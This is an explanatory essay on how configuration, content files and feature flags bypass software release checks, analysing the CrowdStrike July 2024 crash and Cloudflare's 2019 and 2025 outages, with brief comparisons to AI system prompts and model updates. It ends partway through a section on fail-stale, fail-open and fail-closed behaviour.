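# Configuration and content updates that skip the checks on code, from CrowdStrike to AI system prompts

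## How code is released, and why configuration and content take another route

Software that runs on many machines changes constantly, in two ways. Engineers can rewrite the program's source code, build a new version and install it. Or they can leave the program as it is and change what it reads while it runs, such as a settings file, a list of known viruses or a switch that turns a feature on. Most large software companies put new code through a long sequence of checks, but many of them send the other kind of change by a shorter route, which can reach every machine within seconds.

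Updates that take that shorter route have caused large failures. In July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that even companies with extensive testing remain vulnerable. Products that run on language models have a shorter route too. A company can change how its chatbot answers millions of people by editing a paragraph of English instructions, with no new code.

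### One code change from desk to user

Suppose an engineer at an online shop wants to change how the site calculates shipping costs. She edits the source code and submits the edit for peer review, in which a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. The reviewer can catch a forgotten case, such as an order with no delivery address, or a misunderstanding of what the shop wanted. But the reviewer can rarely tell from reading the code how it will behave when ten thousand customers use it at once.

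An automated system then builds the program, stopping if the code is malformed, and tests it. The tests feed in known inputs and compare the results with the right answers (a two-kilogram parcel to Norway must cost a certain amount). They are good at catching old features that the new code has broken, but only where somebody has written a test. A manager or technical lead then approves the release. This catches other problems, such as a release on the eve of a holiday sale or one with no plan for undoing it.

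No test environment matches the real one exactly, so the shop uses a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small group first and widening the release only if measurements stay healthy. Engineers call the first group the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's *Site Reliability Workbook*, gives the example of a faulty version that fails one request in five. If the company installs it everywhere, 20% of all requests fail. Sending only 5% of traffic to the canary reduces the overall failure rate to 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, and the company still learns that the version is faulty.

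Staged rollout catches faults that the earlier steps miss because they appear only under real load, with real data, or in contact with other live systems. Catching them requires measurement. Meta, the owner of Facebook, uses a system that compares machines running the change with similar machines without it, on error rates, crashes, memory use and whatever else a service's owners choose. The comparison is needed because traffic varies through the day, and a fixed limit would raise false alarms at busy hours. Some faults still take hours to show, as KL and colleagues point out, and a rollout cannot wait indefinitely for them.

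The last step is rollback, the return to the previous version. It limits how long a faulty release does damage, since restoring a version that worked is quicker and safer than writing a fix during an outage. Most of Meta's release systems roll back automatically when a health check fails. Together, these reviews, tests, approvals and rollout stages make up the release path.

### What else can change a running product

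Configuration is the set of values a running program reads to decide how to behave, such as how many seconds a web server waits before giving up on a slow visitor. An operator can change these values without rebuilding the program. A content update is data sent to a product that is already installed or running, such as an email filter's daily list of new malicious senders. A feature flag is a switch the program reads at run time to turn part of its behavior on or off without a new release. Our shop could install its new shipping calculation with the flag off and turn the flag on a week later.

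AI products add more kinds of configuration and content. A system prompt is a set of instructions the operator places before the user's messages to steer a language model, for example "Reply in the customer's language and do not discuss competitors". A safety classifier is a separate model that scores inputs or outputs and can block, replace or redirect them. One might score each question by how closely it resembles a request for bomb-making instructions and refuse those above a threshold. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Replacing them replaces the model, even if the product's name and the surrounding code stay the same, so a chatbot that wrote terse answers on Monday may write long ones on Tuesday.

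### Why companies exempt these changes

The strongest reason is speed. Graham-Cumming (2019) explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* why Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other firms' websites, needs it. When somebody discovers a hole in widely used software, someone often publishes a working demonstration of the attack soon afterwards, and attempts to exploit the hole follow. Cloudflare's customers need a filter rule before they have had time to repair their own software. The company's stages for new code can take hours or days, so a rule that went through them could arrive after the attack.

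This argument applies only to emergencies, but exemptions tend to cover non-urgent changes too. Graham-Cumming lists several causes of Cloudflare's 2019 outage, including a procedure that let a non-urgent rule change go worldwide without a staged rollout.

The volume of changes is another reason. Cloudflare's firewall team handled 476 change requests in 60 days, about one every three hours. Facebook's volume was far higher even a decade ago. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes a system in which thousands of engineers changed the site's configuration thousands of times a day. If a company put each of those changes through a day of stages, one at a time, new changes would arrive faster than it could release them.

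People who cannot read a program may also maintain its configuration or content. For example, a fraud analyst may maintain a list of suspicious accounts, and a policy team may write a system prompt. Google's *Configuration Specifics* warns companies not to assume that the people who maintain configuration know general-purpose programming languages. Tools for these editors therefore look like forms and text boxes, and using them does not feel like releasing software.

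Configuration can act much like code, but people accept its exemption from the checks on code partly because they believe that data does nothing by itself and so cannot crash a program. CrowdStrike made a similar distinction between content and code in July 2024. A firewall rule, for example, often contains a regular expression, a compact pattern for matching text. An expression such as `.*.*=.*` is only seven characters long and looks nothing like a program, but the matching engine treats it as instructions to match any run of characters, then another run, then an equals sign, then whatever follows. For each run, the engine first takes as much text as it can. If that leaves no equals sign to match, it goes back, gives up a character and tries again.

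Graham-Cumming counted the steps the engine takes and got 23 for the text `x=x`, 33 for `x=xx`, 45 for `x=xxx` and 555 for twenty x's after the equals sign. These figures fit the formula n² + 7n + 15, where n is the number of x's after the sign. If the formula holds for longer texts, a thousand x's would take just over a million steps. The rule's format is valid, but the rule makes another program do too much work, and one has to run it on the right text to find that out.

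Changing even a plain number can do harm, because the new value can make a program run code that has never been used. *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an article by a Meta engineer from the @Scale technical conference series, says a configuration change can expose a bug in seconds. The bug was already in the code, but the tests passed with the old value. In the talk *Configuration is riskier than code*, Google reliability engineer Jamie Wilkinson argues that companies should treat configuration exactly as they treat code, while admitting that this is harder than it sounds.

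The other belief, that a setting is easy to reverse, is often true. But Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* gives the example of a bad firewall rule that locks its author out, and therefore recommends automatic rollback for any change that might make operators lose control of the system. Meta has had this problem on a larger scale. A bad change there can reach all servers in a few seconds, and @Scale's *Limiting the Blast Radius* describes how recovery slows down when the same change also breaks the tools engineers need to find and undo it. If a change stops a computer from starting, that computer cannot download a correction.

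Another reason is that checks on configuration are a nuisance to build and work with. Hundreds of programs may read one file, so an engineer who wants to test a change on a few machines must first know which programs those are. Meta at first asked the owners of each service to list the files it depended on. The lists went out of date, partly because services also read files through shared libraries that the service owners had never examined. Meta now tracks which servers read which files and tests each change on a small part of every affected service that has enrolled.

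A single failed test blocks a change, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each test added. In an example from @Scale's article, a harmless change that must pass three slightly unreliable tests gets through 86% of the time. Adding three more tests, one of them very unreliable, lowers that to 23%, and removing the worst one raises it to 76%. Engineers who see good changes blocked three times out of four will look for a way around the check. KL and colleagues report that Meta cut the rate of false alarms in its health checks from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year, and that every code and configuration change entering production now passes through those checks. So a company can run code and configuration through the same checks, at least those that measure crashes and errors, if it is willing to keep maintaining them.

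### How often such changes cause outages

The best-known count of outage triggers comes from Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, an appendix to the *Site Reliability Workbook*. After an outage, Google's engineers write a postmortem, a report on what went wrong, using a standard template that has fields for both the trigger and the root cause. Google ranked the eight most frequent triggers in a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. Binary pushes, meaning releases of newly built programs, came first at 37%, followed by configuration pushes at 31% and changes in user behavior at 9%.

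A trigger is the event that sets off an outage, and the underlying fault may lie elsewhere. Software leads Google's separate ranking of root causes, at 41.35%, and configuration pushes may well have exposed some of those software faults. Google also does not give the number of pushes of each kind. If it pushed configuration ten times as often as programs, each configuration push was much less likely to set off an outage. The table supports the claim that configuration sets off nearly as many outages as code, but not Wilkinson's title.

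Facebook's experience suggests that change in general is the danger. *Fail at Scale*, an article in ACM Queue, reports that the company recorded only two weeks without an incident in six months: the week of Christmas and the week when employees were busy writing reviews of one another.

*Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) manually sorted a year of failure reports published by Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud into seven classes of cause. Configuration errors were the most common stated cause, by a wide margin for outages that hit several regions at once. In single regions, overload and machine failures were also leading causes. This pattern would be expected if faulty settings spread across regions while machine failures stay local. But 122 reports, 45.69% of the total, gave no cause, and the study excluded Amazon's cloud because Amazon stated a cause for only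 2.1% of events. The configuration class also includes any configuration error, whether or not it followed a recent change.

*Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) examines the changes that engineers at Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, made as a result of incidents. These changes were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to target server configuration. The paper leaves open whether this is because configuration causes many incidents or only because engineers install protections there afterwards.

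The evidence for AI services is thinner. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They classified by hand the severe incidents that had a detailed explanation, and found that code bugs caused 21.5% of them. The rest had many causes, including configuration, and company policy kept the number of incidents secret. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services. The researchers attribute part of the gap to these services being new, with many still in preview, and part to monitors that Microsoft had adapted from other kinds of software. A monitor that counts crashes, for example, does not detect when a model starts giving bad answers.

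### Five safeguards

The release process for code includes several distinct protections, and a change to configuration, content or a model may get only some of them. Five are worth checking separately.

- Review by a second person. Somebody other than the author reads the change before it goes out. An employee who can publish a new system prompt alone has no such protection.
- Validation against the program that will read the change. A validator is a program that checks a configuration or content file before it is sent out. It should catch more than spelling: Google's examples include a setting that names a directory that does not exist, and one that asks for a thousand times more memory than the machine has. A validator whose rules differ from those of the receiving program can approve a file that the program cannot handle.
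- Testing of the change's effects. Engineers run the product with the new values and observe what it does. For a language model this means reading or scoring its answers, because the likely fault is a behavioral regression, a worsening in what the model does after a change, with no crash or error message.
- Staged rollout. A canary group receives the change first, and the company watches measurements that could reveal the fault before it widens the release.
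- The customer's consent. The customer can delay or refuse the change. One means is a pinned version, a dated model or software version that a customer selects so that it does not change without consent. This matters most where the supplier's change takes effect on a hospital's computers, or inside another company's product.

A bypass can mean skipping only one of these checks. A firewall rule may be reviewed and pass all its tests but still reach every server in the same second. A company may release a new model in careful stages but give customers no say in when it replaces the old one.

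## CrowdStrike, July 2024: a detection file that crashed Windows

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a product that watches a company's computers for signs of an attack and blocks the attacks it recognizes. The Falcon program on each machine, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and files for every other program. If an ordinary program has a fatal error, Windows closes it and keeps running, but a fatal error in the kernel stops the whole computer and brings up a blue screen.

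Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept that risk. A program in the kernel can see activity across the whole machine. It can load before malicious software does, and it is harder to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights. It may also run faster. Microsoft's own security products use the kernel too.

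At 04:09 UTC on Friday, July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Windows sensors a file of detection rules that crashed the machines. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the update was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike named no ongoing attack that the rules had to stop within the hour, so urgency, the usual argument for skipping slow checks, was a weak argument here.

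### Two kinds of content

CrowdStrike updates what its sensor can detect in two ways. The first, Sensor Content, is compiled into the sensor and changes only when CrowdStrike releases a new version. Each version goes through automated and manual tests, then a staged rollout that starts with CrowdStrike's own computers, followed by early adopters and then everyone else. Customers can then run the newest version or stay one or two versions behind.

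Rapid Response Content comes from CrowdStrike's cloud, in files called channel files, which the sensor saves to the computer's disk. It changes what the sensor looks for without changing the sensor's code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), published on August 6, describes the parts that have to work together:

- A Template Type is a blank form for one kind of detection, with a fixed set of fields. It is written in code and belongs to Sensor Content.
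- A Template Instance is a completed form. A detection engineer enters a matching criterion in each field, usually a regular expression. A wildcard in a field matches anything.
- The Content Validator is CrowdStrike's validator for channel files and runs in its cloud.
- The Content Interpreter is the part of the sensor that reads a channel file on the customer's machine and compares its criteria with what is happening there.

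So CrowdStrike released the template through the long process and the rules that filled it in through the short one. The July rules had only one of the five safeguards for code, validation. CrowdStrike did not run them in a sensor first or send them to a canary group. Customers who had deliberately stayed on an older sensor still received them if it was version 7.11 or later.

### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

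CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11 on February 28, 2024. It added a Template Type for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. A definitions file listed 21 fields for this Template Type, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

CrowdStrike tested the form, but all twelve automated test cases had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard accepts anything, so the interpreter never had to look up a value for that field. The stress test on March 5 had the same gap because it used a Template Instance that matched every possible value. Although this is sensible for testing load, it is a poor way to find a missing value. CrowdStrike released the first real instance that day and three more in April. All four worked, but they also had the wildcard in field 21.

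One of the two instances released on July 19 required a specific match in field 21. Engineers write these instances on a screen generated from the definitions file, and the validator checked the finished instance against the same file, so both used 21 fields. Neither step checked the sensor's code, which supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike released the instances relying on the March test, the validator and the success of the four earlier instances.

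A simplified example shows why the success of the earlier rules was no evidence that the new one would work. Suppose the form has three fields, for the program, the pipe and the user, but the sensor supplies values for only the first two. A program called `updater` opens a pipe called `backup7`, so the sensor's list is `updater, backup7`.

| | Program | Pipe | User | Validator | Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
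| Rule A | anything | `backup7` | anything | Three criteria for three fields: pass | Compares the pipe name and finds a match |
| Rule B | anything | `backup7` | `guest` | Three criteria for three fields: pass | Compares the pipe name, then reads a third value from a list of two |

Rule A would not reveal the fault however many times it ran, on any version of Windows, but Rule B fails the first time the pipe name matches. The interpreter could have prevented this by comparing the position of the value the rule uses (3) with the number of values in the list (2) before reading anything. Programmers call this a bounds check, and CrowdStrike's interpreter lacked one for these inputs.

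Without the check, the interpreter read whatever lay in memory after the end of the list. In the memory contents CrowdStrike published from one crashed machine, the list held 20 valid addresses, each pointing to a record that gave the length and location of a piece of text. The next slot held a number that was not a valid address. That slot is where the record for the first piece of text begins, and the lower half of the number is 106, so the interpreter probably read the length of that text, plus some leftover bytes, as an address. The code did check for zero, the usual sign of a missing value, but the number was not zero, so the code tried to read from that address.

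CrowdStrike had designed the interpreter to recover from problematic content, but it could not recover from this error because Windows does not let a program's ordinary error handling catch a read from invalid kernel memory.

Microsoft examined crash reports from customers' machines and confirmed that CrowdStrike's driver had read outside its permitted memory. It also found that a crashed machine had opened Channel File 291, the file with the pipe rules, but did not trace how the file led to the bad read. The explanation about 20 and 21 inputs therefore comes from CrowdStrike, though the published memory contents fit it closely.

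### Six findings and their fixes

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis lists six findings. Some of the fixes were already in place when it appeared, and others had a date.

| Finding | Fix | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing compared the number of fields with the number of values when CrowdStrike compiled the sensor | The compiler now compares them; CrowdStrike found no other mismatched Template Type | In use from July 27 |
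| The interpreter had no bounds check for these inputs | CrowdStrike added the check and corrected the number of values to 21 | Check written July 25; update for existing sensors due August 9 |
| The tests covered too few kinds of matching | Automated tests now put a specific criterion in every field of every Template Type | Done by August 6 |
| The validator contained a logic error | It now accepts only a wildcard in field 21 of this file; a general check compares criteria with the values the sensor supplies | General check due August 19 |
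| CrowdStrike did not test each new instance in the interpreter | It now tests every new instance before release | Done by August 6 |
| Instances had no staged rollout | They now go to a canary group and then to wider groups, with a wait between stages; customers also gained some control over timing | Done by August 6 |

Any one of the first five fixes would have prevented the July crash, but they differ in how well they protect against other faults. The checks added to the compiler and validator look for a mismatch that CrowdStrike now understands. Running each new rule in a real sensor can also expose faults that nobody has thought of. In July, that test would have crashed a test machine as soon as a program used a pipe.

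The staged rollout would not have prevented the crash, but with a canary group of 1%, it would have broken about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million, assuming the affected machines were spread evenly. The fault was unusually easy to notice, because the machines crashed soon after they received the file and then disappeared from the network.

CrowdStrike says the scenario with Channel File 291 is "now incapable of recurring". The claim covers only that scenario, and the bounds check makes it plausible. It is harder to judge from a list of fixes whether the wider release process improved. CrowdStrike hired two outside security firms to review the sensor's code and arranged an independent review of its quality process from development to release.

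### What the driver certificate covered

The part of the sensor that crashed is a driver, a program that runs in the kernel, and Microsoft had certified it. To get a driver signed by Windows Hardware Quality Labs, Microsoft's certification program, a company must put it through tests that include automated code analysis and fuzzing (feeding a program random or malformed input to see whether it breaks). CrowdStrike puts every new Windows sensor release through the program, using the latest channel files available at the time.

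The certification tests could not include files that CrowdStrike had not yet written. Customers already had version 7.11 when CrowdStrike released its first pipe rule on March 5. Any later version certified before July 19 would have been tested only with pipe rules that had a wildcard in field 21. Microsoft also releases drivers gradually if their makers distribute them through Windows Update, but CrowdStrike sent channel files directly from its own cloud.

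Certifying the program could still have protected customers against bad content if the tests had fed the interpreter a wide enough range of bad channel files. CrowdStrike's internal tests included fuzzing before the failure. Afterwards, the company fuzzed the Template Type for Channel File 291 and began fuzzing the code that handles other Rapid Response Content.

Both of CrowdStrike's reports describe Rapid Response Content as configuration data that "is not code or a kernel driver". This is literally true. Microsoft's analysis shows the machine opening the July update as an ordinary file, and it is not among the four drivers Microsoft found. The file was easy to mistake for a driver because its name ends in `.sys` and it sat in the Windows drivers folder. The bug was in the compiled sensor, and with a bounds check the same file would have done no harm.

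Calling the file data explains why it needed no new certificate, but it is a much less convincing reason for lighter checks, because it doesn't make the effects of a new file easier to predict. CrowdStrike's glossary compares channel files to instruction manuals for sensors and defines a Template Instance as a series of instructions. In the crash, an index in Channel File 291 determined which place in memory the driver read. Engineers could therefore make the driver do something it had never done before, in the most sensitive part of Windows, by filling in a field.

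A week after the crash, Microsoft advised keeping only a small part of a security product in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions. Reading content files and managing updates can happen in user mode, where ordinary programs run and Windows can restart one that fails. Microsoft had already moved its own font-reading code out of the kernel.

### Seventy-eight minutes, then days of repair

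CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that stayed offline during that time. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million devices were affected. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services.

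Withdrawing the file kept it from reaching more computers but did not fix those that had already crashed. They had saved the file to disk, and the sensor's driver loads early when Windows starts so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. A restarted machine would load the driver, read the bad file and crash again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) describes machines stuck in this loop, each needing manual repair. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the repair, a simple matter of starting the machine in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and deleting the file. A large company might have had to do this on thousands of machines in many buildings.

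CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of the previous week's level by July 24, and to about 99% of the level before the update by July 29. The number online normally varies by 1% from week to week. These figures include machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still waiting for repair on July 24 must have been higher than 3%.

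Geller, a reporter for the news site Cybersecurity Dive, reports an estimated cost of more than $5 billion for Fortune 500 companies. That figure leaves out public hospitals, government agencies, smaller firms and most businesses outside the United States.

### What Microsoft now asks of security vendors

Microsoft responded mainly by adding conditions to a partnership that security companies need. It met with those companies in September 2024, and Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes talks on how to release updates safely. By November, Geller reports, Microsoft was saying it would require security companies to release every update to their programs gradually.

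Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, the company's program for makers of security software, to release updates to successively larger groups of machines and monitor the results. Members must also test their incident response plans. The rule covers "security product updates" and makes no exception for content, so it appears to include channel files. The announcement does not specify how small the first group must be or how long a vendor must wait before widening a release.

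Members have reason to follow the rule because they get access that other companies do not. David Weston, Microsoft's vice president for operating system security, says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, "If you can't meet the resiliency requirements, you can't be a partner." According to Microsoft's *ELAM prerequisites*, only members can get approval for drivers that start before other software and look for malware. CrowdStrike uses one of these drivers, so losing its membership would threaten a central part of its product.

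Weston calls safe deployment the most important thing a vendor can do, whether its product runs inside or outside the kernel. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, he adds that the test groups must include a realistic mix of locations and hardware. He says dozens of vendors meet the requirements and some need more time. CrowdStrike says it has met them all. These are the companies' own statements, and customers have few ways to check them.

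Microsoft also built Quick Machine Recovery, which lets a computer that cannot start normally download a fix through the Windows recovery system, with no technician present. When Microsoft announced its general release for summer 2025, the feature was on by default for Windows 11 Home, but administrators had to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions. Businesses suffered most in the 2024 outage, so the feature's value in a similar one would depend on how many of them had turned it on.

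Microsoft has since tightened its rules for drivers too, announcing a Driver Quality Initiative in May 2026. Windows Latest's *Microsoft’s Windows 11 quality reset now targets bad drivers behind crashes* (2026) reports stricter certification requirements and closer vetting of driver makers. Windows Central's *Microsoft is raising the bar and making major changes* adds that signing will involve many new tests. More thorough tests may find more missing bounds checks, but they still take place before the vendor writes later content updates.

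The larger technical change lets security products do more of their work outside the kernel. Microsoft's *What's next* announces the general release of the Windows endpoint security platform on November 17, 2026. With the platform, Windows itself watches files, processes and some other activity, notifies the security product and blocks what the product's rules forbid. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first products that use it for the end of 2026. CrowdStrike planned to support it in Falcon in the first quarter of 2027, when Microsoft expected to preview a version of its own Defender that does the same.

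CrowdStrike describes the platform as an addition to Falcon's kernel protection, so the kernel driver is likely to stay. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* notes that Microsoft has not banned such drivers in general. A security program outside the kernel can still freeze, slow the computer down or apply a wrong rule, but Windows is more likely to recover.

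## Cloudflare, 2019 to 2026: rules, data files and switches sent worldwide in seconds

CrowdStrike's bad file sat on computers that belonged to other companies, so repairs took days. Cloudflare runs its own servers and can correct a mistake on all of them at once. But Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of the world's web traffic passes through the company, so one bad change can cut off many unrelated websites. A firewall rule did this in July 2019, and a data file and an off switch did it in late 2025. Each change reached the whole network within seconds.

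### July 2, 2019: a rule that passed its tests

The 2019 rule got more checks than CrowdStrike's file did. An engineer made a small change to the rules that detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants malicious code in a web page. According to Graham-Cumming, Cloudflare's process required a colleague's approval, an automated system built and tested the rules, and the change had written plans for rollout and rollback. The change went out at 13:42 UTC. The first alarm came three minutes later, and Cloudflare soon lost 80% of its traffic.

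The engineer had released the rule in a trial mode, which let Cloudflare measure the rule's accuracy without blocking any requests. The servers still had to run the rule on real requests, and its regular expression used up their processor capacity.

The rule skipped only the staged rollout. Cloudflare released new software over hours or days, first to a site that carried only employees' traffic, then to one with a few non-paying customers, then to three canary sites with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the whole network. Rules went out through Quicksilver, a database that copies settings to every Cloudflare server, and 99% of its changes reached every machine within 2.29 seconds. Since the rule overloaded servers within three minutes of being applied to ordinary traffic, a canary site would almost certainly have revealed the problem.

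Engineers took until 14:00 to identify the firewall as the cause. They decided to turn it off worldwide, but the outage had locked them out of their own control panel, and some had lost access because their credentials had expired. They sent the command at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later.

### Why the rule was slow, and why the tests missed it

The harmful part of the rule reduces to `.*.*=.*`, the pattern that takes 23 steps to match `x=x` and 555 steps if twenty x's follow the equals sign. The engine tries each way of dividing the text between the first two runs of characters, starting with the longest:

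| Attempt | First run takes | Second run takes | Next character | Equals sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x=x` | nothing | none left | No |
| 2 | `x=` | `x` | none left | No |
| 3 | `x=` | nothing | `x` | No |
| 4 | `x` | `=x` | none left | No |
| 5 | `x` | `=` | `x` | No |
| 6 | `x` | nothing | `=` | Yes |

The 23 steps are the smaller operations that make up these six attempts. With n x's after the equals sign, the engine makes (n + 2)(n + 3)/2 attempts, or 253 for twenty x's. Doubling the length of a long text therefore roughly quadruples the work.

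Text that does not match can take even more steps, because the engine has to try every possibility before it gives up. Graham-Cumming counted 4,067 steps for twenty x's with no equals sign. Adding a semicolon to the end of the pattern raises the count for `x=` followed by twenty x's from 555 to 5,353, because that text has no semicolon and so no longer matches.

Ken Thompson published a way around this in 1968. His method reads the text once and keeps track of every point in the pattern it could have reached. After reading `x`, it could be in either of the first two runs. After `=`, it could also be past the equals sign. The work grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Cloudflare's engine did not work this way, and the company decided to replace it with one with a guaranteed limit on running time.

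Cloudflare's tests sent the firewall a large collection of web requests and checked that it blocked the attacks and let the rest through, but they did not check for excessive processor use. Timing the tests might not have helped either. The logs showed that they took no longer with the bad rule than before, evidently because the test requests contained no text that made the engine backtrack heavily. Cloudflare used to have a protection against expressions that used too much processor time, but someone had removed it by mistake a few weeks earlier while rewriting the firewall to use less processor time.

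Cloudflare restored the protection, inspected all 3,868 rules by hand and planned to measure each rule's performance in testing. It also promised to release rules in stages, as it did software, but kept the option to release them worldwide instantly during an active attack. The promise covered firewall rules, but Quicksilver carried many other kinds of configuration.

### November 18, 2025: a data file that was too long

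One of those was a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, a machine-learning model that scores each request by how likely it is to come from a program rather than a person. The file lists the features, or traits of a request, that the model uses. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to every server so that the detector could keep up with new kinds of bots.

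Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query used to build the file retrieved a table's columns without specifying the database. It had previously returned columns from only one database, but the new permissions also gave it access to the underlying tables in a second one, so the same columns appeared more than once in the file.

The model normally used about 60 features, and Cloudflare's proxy, the program that handles each request, had reserved memory for no more than 200. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but that would give only about 120 features, so the number of entries must have more than doubled.

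Unlike CrowdStrike's interpreter, the proxy checked the size of what it was reading. But the programmers had handled the result of the check with `unwrap()`, a command in the Rust programming language that takes a result if there is one and otherwise stops the program. A list of bot traits was too long, so the check failed, the program stopped, and visitors to many websites got an error page.

The network then recovered and failed again several times, because Cloudflare was applying the new permissions gradually across its group of database machines. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had them. A bad file brought the network down, and the next good one brought it back. Once every machine had the new permissions, every file was bad and the network stayed down.

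Cloudflare had staged the rollout of the change that started the outage. The database machines stayed healthy and answered the query accurately. The failure occurred in a different system, which received the resulting file everywhere at once. Checking only the database's health during the rollout would have revealed no problem.

The repeated recoveries also made the fault harder to diagnose. Engineers first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, hosted by another company, happened to fail at the same time. They stopped the system from producing new files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Spotify, Uber, Zoom and X among the services affected.

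Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked likely bots also blocked human visitors.

### December 5, 2025: a switch that looked harmless

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a serious vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The firewall had to examine up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes, and engineers were releasing that change in stages. During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off.

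Cloudflare used a kill switch, a feature flag that disables a malfunctioning rule. The switch went through the company's global configuration system, which did not roll out changes in stages (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

The testing tool depended on a rule whose action, "execute", was to run another set of rules. The kill switch correctly made the proxy skip this rule. But the code that later collected results still treated it as an "execute" rule and tried to read the record of the other rules' results. That record did not exist because those rules had not run, so the proxy returned an error.

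This bug had been in the code for many years. Engineers had used the kill switch successfully in earlier incidents, but never on an "execute" rule, so the faulty code had not run. CrowdStrike's earlier detection rules had likewise worked without running the faulty code in its software.

The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers on the older proxy who used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. The newer proxy did not have the bug, but it was the one that crashed in November, so moving everyone to it sooner would have prevented the December outage and made the November one worse.

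The engineers had rolled out the riskier-looking change in stages but sent the harmless-looking one to every server at once. Websites with the affected setup returned an error for almost every request, so even one canary site serving a few such customers would have revealed the problem.

### Code Orange and Snapstone

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), published on December 19, announced a repair program that took priority over all other work. The company acknowledged that it had not used its software release process for configuration changes. It also said near-instant worldwide changes were useful in many cases but "rarely necessary", which weakens the usual argument for exempting configuration from slow checks.

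Cloudflare releases software through what it calls health-mediated deployment, a staged rollout with automatic rollback. Each team decides in advance which measurements show success or failure, how quickly the release should spread and what to do if it fails. Teams can set longer waits if their faults take longer to appear, or stricter limits if they cannot tolerate errors, though stricter limits cause more false alarms.

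Teams could already do this for configuration, but each had to build much of it alone, and few parts of the network did it consistently. Cloudflare therefore built Snapstone, which packages a configuration change and releases it in the same way. The package can hold a data file, like the one that failed in November, or a single switch, like the one in December. With Snapstone, a new bot file would reach a small share of traffic first, and a rise in error pages there would stop the release.

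Cloudflare gave itself until the end of March 2026 to finish the work. Its *Code Orange* (2026), published on May 1, announced that the work was complete. Cloudflare said its internal configuration changes now spread gradually "in most cases", and that teams whose products handle customer traffic use this method for all their configuration. It has not published a list of exceptions.

It is also unclear how staging works for a file that changes every few minutes. A new version every five minutes makes 288 a day. Cloudflare's example of frequent staged releases, the system that runs customers' programs on its servers, had just over 50 in a week, often overlapping. Either the stages for the bot file are very short, which leaves little time to notice a slow fault, or Cloudflare now releases the file less often.

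Cloudflare has split the system that runs customers' programs into separate copies for different groups of customers. It updates the copy for free customers first, which makes them the canary group for paying customers. A faulty release should break only a small percentage of free customers' traffic before the system reverses it.

Other parts of the program deal with how engineers write code and respond to emergencies. Cloudflare's engineering rules, called the Codex, ban `unwrap()` outside tests and build scripts. AI tools check code against the rules and request additional human review when they find a possible violation. Cloudflare claims that enforcing these rules earlier would have stopped the faulty code behind both 2025 outages. This is plausible for the November bug, which was a use of `unwrap()` that the Codex bans. The December bug had been in the code for years, so the reviewers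 would have had to catch it long before anyone knew it mattered.

Cloudflare also built backup ways for engineers to get into 18 essential services during an outage, and more than 200 employees practiced using them on April 7, 2026. Security systems had kept engineers from the tools they needed during the 2019 outage and both 2025 outages.

### Keeping the old file, failing open or failing closed

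Code Orange also changed what a machine does when it receives a bad file. A program that cannot use a new file has three reasonable options:

- It can fail stale, which means it keeps using the last file that worked.
- It can fail open, which means it lets traffic through without the check that needed the file.
- It can fail closed, which means it blocks traffic until the check works again.

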